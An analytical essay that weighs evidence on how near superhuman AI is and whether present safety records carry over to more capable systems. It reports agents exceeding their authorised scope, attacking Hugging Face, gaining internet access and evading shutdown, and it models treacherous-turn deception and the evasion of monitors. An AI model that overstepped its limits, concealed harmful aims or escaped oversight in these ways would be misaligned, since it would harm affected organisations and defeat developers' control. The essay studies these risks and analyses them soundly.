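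The paradox describes the order in which engineers have solved problems, not a permanent limit on what machines can do. In 2021, Mitchell listed holding a conversation and making sense of what we see among the things that are easy for people but hard for machines. Chatbots now hold conversations, and Waymo's cars interpret busy streets well enough to crash less often than people do.

Mitchell described two more fallacies. One is naming a program or a test after the human ability its designers hope for. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". A program can beat people on a test called "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and journalists will still report that computers read better than people. The other fallacy is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain, so a program could have it without a body.

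Mitchell's version of the first-step fallacy is the only one of these objections limited to narrow systems, because it concerns the step from one task to all tasks. A general-purpose model is already partway there because it can do many tasks. The objection that intelligence depends on having a body applies more strongly to a language model than to a driverless car. Moravec's paradox applies to both kinds of system, and wishful names mislead people about both.

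Brooks's distinction matters less when one model performs many unrelated tasks, since we can then observe a range of abilities instead of guessing at them from one. It still matters, as the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the launch as the moment when AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, but it ran with specialised software that rival developers could not use. It scored 62.7 percent with the test's neutral software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the world.

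### How far should one success move an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It works with odds, the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the success if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the success if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the success is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

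The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 0.25) that developers will build a superintelligence within 25 years. She then learns that a narrow system has matched dermatologists. She thinks this had a 90 percent chance if superintelligence is on the way, and still an 80 percent chance if it isn't, because a skin classifier needs no general intelligence. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises her odds to about 0.28 and her estimate from 20 to about 22 percent.

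Suppose she learns instead that one model can do many unrelated tasks. She thinks this had a 60 percent chance of happening if superintelligence is on the way and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The ratio is 3, so her odds rise to 0.75 and her estimate to about 43 percent. She had considered the general-purpose model less likely than the skin classifier in both cases, but it changes her estimate more because the ratio between its two probabilities is larger.

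Several narrow successes together are still weak evidence that superhuman systems are near. If driving, cancer detection and template news each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and were independent, they would raise a 20 percent estimate to only 26 percent. But they are not fully independent, because driving and image reading both benefited from the same advances in neural networks.

Failure would have been more informative. On the same numbers, she put the chance that nobody could build a good skin classifier at 10 percent if superintelligence is on the way and 20 percent if it isn't. If engineers had failed, her estimate that superintelligence is on the way should have fallen from 20 to 11 percent. Success raises it by only two points because she expected success either way.

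People who disagree about AI will disagree about the 20 percent figure for the general-purpose model. Someone who thinks that a language model does many tasks by learning a separate shortcut for each might put it at 50 percent. The ratio then falls to 1.2, and the model raises the estimate only to 23 percent, hardly more than the skin classifier did.

### What driving, scans and news add

Waymo's cars are better evidence that superhuman systems are nearer than a chess program is, because Moravec thought seeing and moving would be the hardest abilities to give machines. The cars show that engineers can do this on streets they have mapped. But Waymo has had to correct its software separately for school buses, coned-off lanes, floods and hand signals, most of which a driver with general competence would have handled from the start.

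Each medical tool answers one question, and by 2017 neural networks were already good at sorting everyday photographs, so their success with skin lesions was not very surprising. It is more interesting that the Stanford team could adapt one of those networks to skin diseases. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks also power speech recognition, machine translation and game-playing programs. Success in so many fields is stronger evidence about the method than any single product provides. A single trained model that did all of these things would be stronger evidence still, because an engineer must now collect new data and train a new network for each product.

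In news writing, the switch to language models changed the value of the evidence more than it changed the articles. Quakebot's likelihood ratio was about 1, because filling in a template requires no advance in AI. GPT-3's articles were no better than a competent reporter's, but the same model could also do unrelated tasks. A language model that writes dull weather reports therefore has more bearing on how near superhuman AI is than systems used in cars or cancer clinics, where a mistake can kill someone. This makes the ranking of the three applications as evidence almost the reverse of their ranking by practical importance.

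### Late taxis and busy radiologists

Sceptics sometimes infer the opposite, that the danger from superhuman AI must be remote, because driverless taxis arrived years after their makers' deadlines and hospitals still compete for radiologists.

This is partly right. People who build or invest in AI have often predicted results too early, which is a reason to trust their next prediction less. The delays themselves are weaker evidence, because a company could have a very capable driving system and still need permits, vehicles, depots and proof that rare errors would not kill anyone. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because much of their work is not reading images. If delays like these had a 70 percent chance of occurring with superintelligence on the way and an 80 percent chance otherwise (again illustrative numbers), they would lower a 20 percent estimate that it is on the way to about 18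 percent.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for expecting slow change. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent, and offer their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for policy.

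Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which people tend to confuse. In its example of language models, the invention is the model itself and the innovation is a product such as an AI code editor. Diffusion begins when individuals use the product to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt how they live and work. Capability, reliability and diffusion can each advance at a different speed. A model may solve a problem once and fail the next time, and organisations may take years to change their habits and rules to use a reliable product, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In skin cancer detection, for example, the Stanford network matched dermatologists in 2017, and NICE recommended DERM, with conditions, eight years later.

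If the three speeds really differ, though, slow diffusion is poor evidence of slow progress in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework therefore undermines the sceptical argument from the late arrival of driverless taxis, and supports a claim about impact instead. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their thesis, describes a long causal chain between better AI and effects on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, accepts their points about reliability and slow adoption but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate how large the impact will be.

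Slow adoption elsewhere need not delay the use of AI inside the laboratories that build it. A laboratory needs no permit, hospital or customer to use its own model, so its staff can start on the day training ends. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models, trained between the summer and October of 2026, were behind the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. At OpenAI, the daily work done by AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, according to the Russian news site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

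Laboratories can also tolerate unreliable systems. When an agent writes a faulty experiment, a researcher loses some time and computing power, while a car that misreads a closed lane may kill a road worker. This is a strong reason to doubt that slow adoption will delay more capable AI. It is a weaker objection to the claim that catastrophe depends on deployment, because a dangerous system would still need access to something outside the laboratory, which is the third condition that Bengio and colleagues set out.

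### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

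chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50 percent), and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is shorter.

METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons (the length of task a model can finish, in human working time) above 16 hours, so METR added much longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

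"Time horizon" refers to how long a task would take a person, who is more like a new contractor than an experienced employee who knows the project. Models usually finish several times faster. The term is itself something of a wishful mnemonic, because readers often take it to mean how long an AI system can work alone. A 50 percent horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

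The estimates are imprecise. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One reason is that long tasks are expensive to test on people. When METR (2026) revised its tasks that month, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

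Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier when a computer can recognise success. The November update therefore included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

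A horizon of a working week is strong evidence about checkable technical work but weak evidence about everything else. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. But checkable technical work makes up a large part of AI research, so these results matter more than their narrow subject suggests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months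 at OpenAI's, close to METR's own figure. Forecasters derived the rule from METR's results, however, so this agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Both measures also depend mostly on tests that a computer can mark, so they would miss a lack of judgement.

### AI doing AI research

If AI systems could do most AI research, better systems might follow quickly and then speed up the research further. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the modern version of the one Good described in 1965. It is also the explanation Brooks demanded of how today's systems might lead to much more capable ones.

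METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

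In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

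Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. The company's overall pace only doubled, so if their estimate was accurate, something else must have held the company back, perhaps the time its experiments take to run. The employees may instead have overestimated their productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

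OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warned that the two dates are not strictly comparable, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

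iXBT reports that OpenAI's specialists credited humans with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest Astra models, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. Staff also thought they were better than AI at choosing research directions, but one of them was not at all sure this would remain true for long.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made one of the faster projections of 2026. Mowshowitz quotes him as extrapolating Anthropic's internal data to conclude that its model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes the trend continues, and it covers research at only one company. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, though this is a company target rather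 than a neutral forecast. METR gave no date, but it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months and considered further acceleration a significant risk. It added that it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

Recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

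Naam expects slower progress and argues that forecasters have relied on tests much cleaner than real work. He calculates that on actual tasks inside the companies, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only when the task would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths that forecasters project from the Epoch index are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, systems can by now complete coding tasks that would take a person several months, which is more than 100 times too long by Naam's estimate. The project has since revised its forecasts, and it had warned that real work might differ from METR's tasks.

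Naam also says that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasters expected. A rough calculation suggests that this is compatible with OpenAI's success rates, which doubled for the two-to-four-hour tasks and rose even more for the longer ones. The calculation treats OpenAI's two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws METR's curve through the published success rates. The 50 percent horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80 percent horizon rises only from 12.7 to 16.4 minutes. Agents improved a lot at long tasks they used to fail, but much less at completing short ones reliably.

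The table extends these trends until AI can complete tasks that would take a person a month, or 160 working hours.

| Tasks and success rate | Horizon in late 2026 | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 40 hours | 3.6 months | mid-2027 |
| OpenAI's own research, 50% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's own research, 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

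The bottom row is the least certain, because it depends on two dates seven months apart and on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. On METR's own tasks, the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so the slow growth at OpenAI may not last. Growth could also slow in every row, because developers have recently devoted a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

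The relevant row depends on how a laboratory uses the system. If researchers can quickly check an agent's work, a 50 percent success rate may be enough, since they can run several agents and keep the best result. If checking takes as long as doing the work, they need a rate closer to 80 percent or higher. A system that completed month-long research tasks would not necessarily be a superintelligence, because it would also need the judgement to decide which research was worth doing. METR's request for new AI evaluations is a useful test of this judgement, because no program can mark the answers. So far, METR's staff have found no answers that they would use.

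## Does a good safety record today show that more capable systems will be safe?

A system's safety record is good evidence about that system as long as it keeps doing the same work in the same conditions. It is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, and it can't establish the risk of a disaster that could happen only once. Waymo's cars have driven far enough to show that they injure fewer people than human drivers do, but this has little bearing on whether people could control a system with aims of its own. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI exceeded their instructions are more relevant. OpenAI paused training in response, but its fixes after the first serious incident did not prevent another.

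### Bostrom's driverless truck

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom told a story about how an improving safety record could mislead people. In the passage, reproduced as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, AI systems gradually come to operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Most work well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to the software's errors of judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation, others for smarter systems with more common sense, and a few predict catastrophe.

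Engineers then build smarter systems, and cars crash less often and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer. Eventually a research group tests a system with general intelligence in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop it doing any damage, and the more intelligent it becomes, the more reassuringly it behaves. After years of failed predictions of catastrophe, with large industries and many scientists' careers now dependent on AI, the researchers release the system and it destroys humanity.

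Bostrom's explanation is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The truck crashed because its software misjudged the road, and better judgement prevents such crashes. But better judgement makes a system with harmful aims more dangerous, because the system becomes better at achieving them. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops cooperating.

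The part of Bostrom's story about cars has largely come true, but this does little to confirm the rest. People who expect superhuman AI to be harmless would also have expected cars to get safer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The story shows only that a safety record can improve before a catastrophe. To show that the catastrophe is a serious possibility, Bostrom needs the premise that a capable system might behave well while it is weak for reasons that no longer apply once it is strong.

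### Why good behaviour might stop

People sometimes behave well for reasons that lapse. An employee who intends to rob the safe may be scrupulous with the petty cash until someone gives her the key. A simple calculation shows how the same could be true of an AI system with an aim its developers did not intend. Let V be how far the system would advance that aim by continuing to cooperate, and G how far it would advance it by successfully defying its developers. If it tries and fails, they shut it down and it achieves nothing. Defiance then serves its aim better when:

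chance that defiance succeeds > V ÷ G

Suppose V is 60 percent of G. The system cooperates when its chance of success is 10, 30 or 59 percent, but not once it rises above 60 percent. Developers who watched its abilities grow from 10 to 59 percent would see perfect behaviour throughout, and could not tell from that record that the system was close to the threshold.

Bostrom warned against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. A system might accept its own destruction if it expected its developers to give the next version a similar aim. It might even malfunction in a way that falsely reassured the engineers who examined it.

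An AI's behaviour could also become dangerous without any earlier deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose aim is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and it gets better at both as it becomes more capable. Then it works out how to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its aim has not changed, but it has found a more effective way to achieve it.

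To deceive people deliberately, a system needs an aim that reaches beyond its current task, an understanding that people are watching, and an expectation of better opportunities later. It must also estimate its chances accurately. A system that put its chance of success at 70 percent when it was really 10 would act too soon, and its developers would probably catch it. If capabilities grow gradually across many systems, some of the earliest attempts should be premature and serve as warnings to everyone else. Bostrom's story includes no such failures, and they might not occur in reality either if capability rose so fast that developers went from a harmless system to an unstoppable one in a single step.

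Concealment could also be very hard if developers could inspect a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The system would then have to disguise its plans while still using them, a problem considered in *Making your mental contents look innocuous while maintaining their semantic content*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

One participant proposed a way to observe treacherous turns safely. Developers would give a system a strong preference for running a script that prints "I Win" and shuts the system down, but would withhold the code needed to run it. Once the system could talk someone into revealing the code, or escape and find it, it would do so, run the script and shut down. This could show how capable a system must be before it turns on its developers, and whether the developers would notice in advance. But since they would have given the system its aim deliberately, the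 test could not show how often ordinary training produces a hidden one.

### Can test results count as evidence?

Testing a system thoroughly before release is an obvious answer to Bostrom, but a system planning a treacherous turn would pass the tests. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares this objection to an argument that sceptical theists make in the debate about God.

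Some philosophers argue that apparently pointless suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that God might have reasons beyond our comprehension, so we can't infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI system is benevolent from the fact that it seems so. In both arguments, the inference fails because the mind being judged is far superior to ours.

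Danaher saw two possible consequences of Bostrom's argument that no observation can count as evidence that an advanced AI system is safe. The argument might be absurd, because it would apply to any advanced system, however well it behaved. Or it might be a further reason for alarm, because people would be building something they could never learn to trust. Danaher did not think concern about AI was foolish, and said that legitimate worries could easily survive his criticism. He wanted both sides to be clearer about whether they were claiming that something was possible or that it was probable.

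Passing safety tests can make a system much more likely to be safe, while also making it slightly more likely to have a concealed harmful aim. Suppose that before testing, developers think a new system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, a 25 percent chance of having an ordinary fault and a 5 percent chance of concealing a harmful aim. Their tests catch 90 percent of ordinary faults but no concealed aims. If the system passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 90 percent, the chance of an ordinary fault falls to about 3 percent, and the chance of a concealed aim rises to 6.5 percent.

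The tests were therefore well worth doing, although they cannot detect two-thirds of the remaining danger. If the developers could also catch half of the concealed aims, perhaps by inspecting the system's internals, a pass would reduce that danger to about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about AI risk will mostly disagree about the 5 percent. But test results can be evidence of safety even if they don't rule out the treacherous turn.

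### How much does a clean record prove?

Even without deception, a record with no disasters proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a disaster has probability p in each trial. The chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

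(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for use with more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can estimate that its rate is at most 3 percent. If the true rate were higher, 100 operations in a row without the complication would happen less than one time in 20.

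Driving is much safer per mile than surgery is per operation, so it takes far more trials to prove anything about deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula for the distance is:

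n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here C is the required confidence, 95 percent, and R is the chance of completing a mile without a death, 99.99999891 percent. The required distance without a death is therefore about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum needed to show that the cars are probably no worse than people. Showing that they are better takes longer. For cars that are really 20 percent safer, the table's fourth column gives the distances needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and the last column gives the time needed to cover them at Waymo's current pace of about 4 million miles a week.

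| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any event to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion | 54 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million | 40 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million | 16 weeks |

We can therefore use a safety record to judge common events long before we can use it to judge rare ones. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are plenty for judging injuries, but only about the minimum needed to judge deaths. One death would raise that minimum to about 435 million miles. Waymo's taxis also drive on a different mix of roads from Americans as a whole, so a fair test would need a different human rate.

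Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They also pointed out that this gets harder as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer of the events that researchers need to count.

### Conditions that must stay the same

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. If the system or its surroundings change, the old trials may no longer apply. An update in August 2025 gave Waymo's cars a fault around school buses that their earlier miles could not have revealed. The human benchmark changes too. The American road death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure.

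Developers of general-purpose models deliberately make them more capable every few months. A new model resembles its predecessor, so the old safety record is still some evidence, but the new model's added capabilities are what matter for Bostrom's argument. A million conversations with one model also aren't a million independent trials, because all the copies share the same faults.

The method also assumes that someone survives to record the failures. After an existential catastrophe nobody would be compiling statistics, so anyone who looks at the record will find zero catastrophes, whatever the risk was. The number of trials is small too. If each year with highly capable AI counts as one trial, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 26 percent a year. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 catastrophe-free years.

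The 26 percent is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate would be a mistake because it ignores everything people know apart from the ten years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022), a statistics paper about events that have not yet happened, warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire when they feed into later decisions. Someone who multiplied 26 percent by the value of humanity's whole future would get an enormous expected loss, mostly because ten years is a short time. The paper advises analysts to be "candid" instead of "conservative", and to state what they already believe and why. For existential risk, this means the reasons for expecting a system to be safe or dangerous matter far more than a short history without disasters.

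Having only one chance also makes ordinary engineering harder. *Existential risk from AI* points out that engineers have not always prevented catastrophic faults in expensive space probes, even though they have long known that faults are difficult to repair after launch. In his review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler notes that a failed spacecraft sets its builders back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, after which they can try again. According to the book, people who lost control of a superintelligence would not get a second attempt. If so, a safety record could help only by revealing less serious faults beforehand.

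### Learning from smaller failures

Many people expect a good safety record today to carry over to more capable systems. If companies introduce AI gradually, faults should appear while they are small, and companies and regulators can correct them before anyone depends on a more powerful version. They don't have to wait for a disaster to find dangerous faults, because injuries on the road are about 70 times as common as deaths, and a fault that injures people will often be one that could kill them.

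Kalra and Paddock recommended something similar for cars. They proposed pilot studies, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and rules designed from the start to change as evidence arrived. NICE's three-year recommendation of the skin cancer tool DERM works this way. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that early release could make driverless cars as good as the average human sooner and save more lives overall. It also warns that a crash by a car released too early could provoke a public backlash severe enough to stop the industry.

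Learning from failures works only if the dangerous fault first appears in a milder form, someone notices it, and engineers find and remove the real cause before the next large increase in capability. Automated driving mostly meets these conditions. A car that enters a closed lane usually does so in public view, and it doesn't become vastly more capable while its makers investigate.

Elon Musk, who runs an AI company as well as Tesla, worries about the timing of regulation. *Existential risk from AI* quotes him as saying that a regulator is normally set up many years after bad things happen and the public protests. Past technologies left time for this process because none of them threatened civilisation. Because regulation is slow, work on it has to start earlier, and if a dangerous system arrives first, regulators will learn the right lesson too late.

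Bostrom raises a different objection with a story in which institutions do learn quickly from accidents. They correctly respond to truck and drone accidents by giving the machines better judgement, but this success persuades the institutions that better judgement is the solution to AI safety in general. The value of small failures therefore depends on whether they have the same causes as large ones.

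### Are a classifier's mistakes small versions of the feared ones?

Skin cancer classifiers that react to rulers or ink have learned a rule that usually gives the same answers as the intended one on the training images but different answers elsewhere. Bostrom describes a similar problem with an AI system meant to make its sponsor happy, which it could do through good work or by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. While the system is weak, it can only do good work, so developers cannot tell whether it has learned to help or to produce happiness by any means. Ordinary testing misses the problem in both cases because it doesn't include the conditions in which the two rules lead to different results.

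Shortcut learning therefore supports part of the existential argument. It shows that training can produce a rule nobody intended and that good test results can hide it, even when the system cannot deceive anyone. Under distribution shift, the fault may become visible only after release, when conditions change. If a superintelligence can by definition do things no earlier system could, it will meet some new conditions.

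The resemblance ends when someone tries to correct the mistake. Cropping the ink out of the pictures nearly eliminated one classifier's false alarms, and the classifier did not resist the change because it only turns an image into a probability. A system that pursued an unintended aim could treat the correction as an obstacle. Greater capability usually makes a classifier's errors rarer, but it would help such a system get around the correction and pursue its aim more effectively.

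A driverless car has an aim in a limited sense, because it plans a route and tries to reach a destination. But it predicts traffic only a few seconds ahead and cannot influence the engineers who write its next update. After California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company stopped sending its cars there. The coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe is a slightly better model of the feared failure, since it used its intact navigation skills to reach the wrong place, but it did not try to stop anyone from retraining it.

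Some safety research could apply to both narrow AI and AGI. Researchers at Google have proposed work on problems common to the two, according to *Existential risk from AI*. For instance, a method that warns a hospital when an image is unfamiliar to a classifier might also help developers notice when a more general system is operating outside its training. But researchers can't use a classifier to test whether a safeguard would withstand a system trying to get past it. They need systems that carry out long tasks and can act on the world around them to test that.

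### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

Such systems existed by 2026, and some of them did more than their developers had authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had also exceeded their instructions, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, agents took public information from a regulator's website and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to expose non-public information. The same month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

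OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, its second pause in three months, and said it expected to have to pause again. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking the models' internet access. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

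These incidents are closer to the feared failures than anything a car or a classifier has done, because the agents were pursuing goals over many steps and some got past barriers meant to contain them. OpenAI's difficulties were with its most capable models, whereas in Bostrom's story each smarter system behaves better than the last. However, a count of affected organisations can't show whether agents are becoming less reliable per task or companies are running many more of them, just as Tesla's injury claims can't show a failure rate without its mileage.

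These incidents give some support to the view that institutions learn. The failures came to light while people could still stop the agents, as would be expected of premature attempts. Nothing in these reports indicates that an agent had deliberately behaved well while waiting for a better opportunity. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that, in the September incident, monitoring software flagged the model's behaviour within minutes and a person soon began to review it. OpenAI later added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the access.

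OpenAI also had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. Exame notes that researchers gave the agents code and hints, so the exercise was better for finding weaknesses than for measuring what agents would discover alone. But OpenAI used the agents' skill to improve the safeguards, which is an advantage of having capable systems before they become uncontrollable.

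Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. In September, the model did not shut down automatically as OpenAI expected, and it kept running for more than two hours after the alert. OpenAI considers its new protections good enough to resume training, but accepts that future models may find other gaps.

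Weak monitoring can also make a safety record look better than it should. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A company that counts unobserved actions as harmless will overestimate n, and may also miss the events it is trying to count.

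Outside checks are one remedy, as NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus repair showed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

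## Which should come first, present uses and harms or the long-run danger?

People who want AI's present uses and harms to come first usually make one or more of four claims: that the long-run danger is remote, that nobody can usefully work on it yet, that it draws attention away from other problems, and that talk of it helps AI companies. The first two were easier to defend in 2015 than they are now. The third is partly right, since money and researchers' time are limited, and the fourth could be right without making the danger any smaller. Safer roads and earlier cancer diagnosis are good reasons not to delay AI needlessly, but the limits proposed in 2025 and 2026 would barely affect driverless cars or medical scanners.

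### The case for the present

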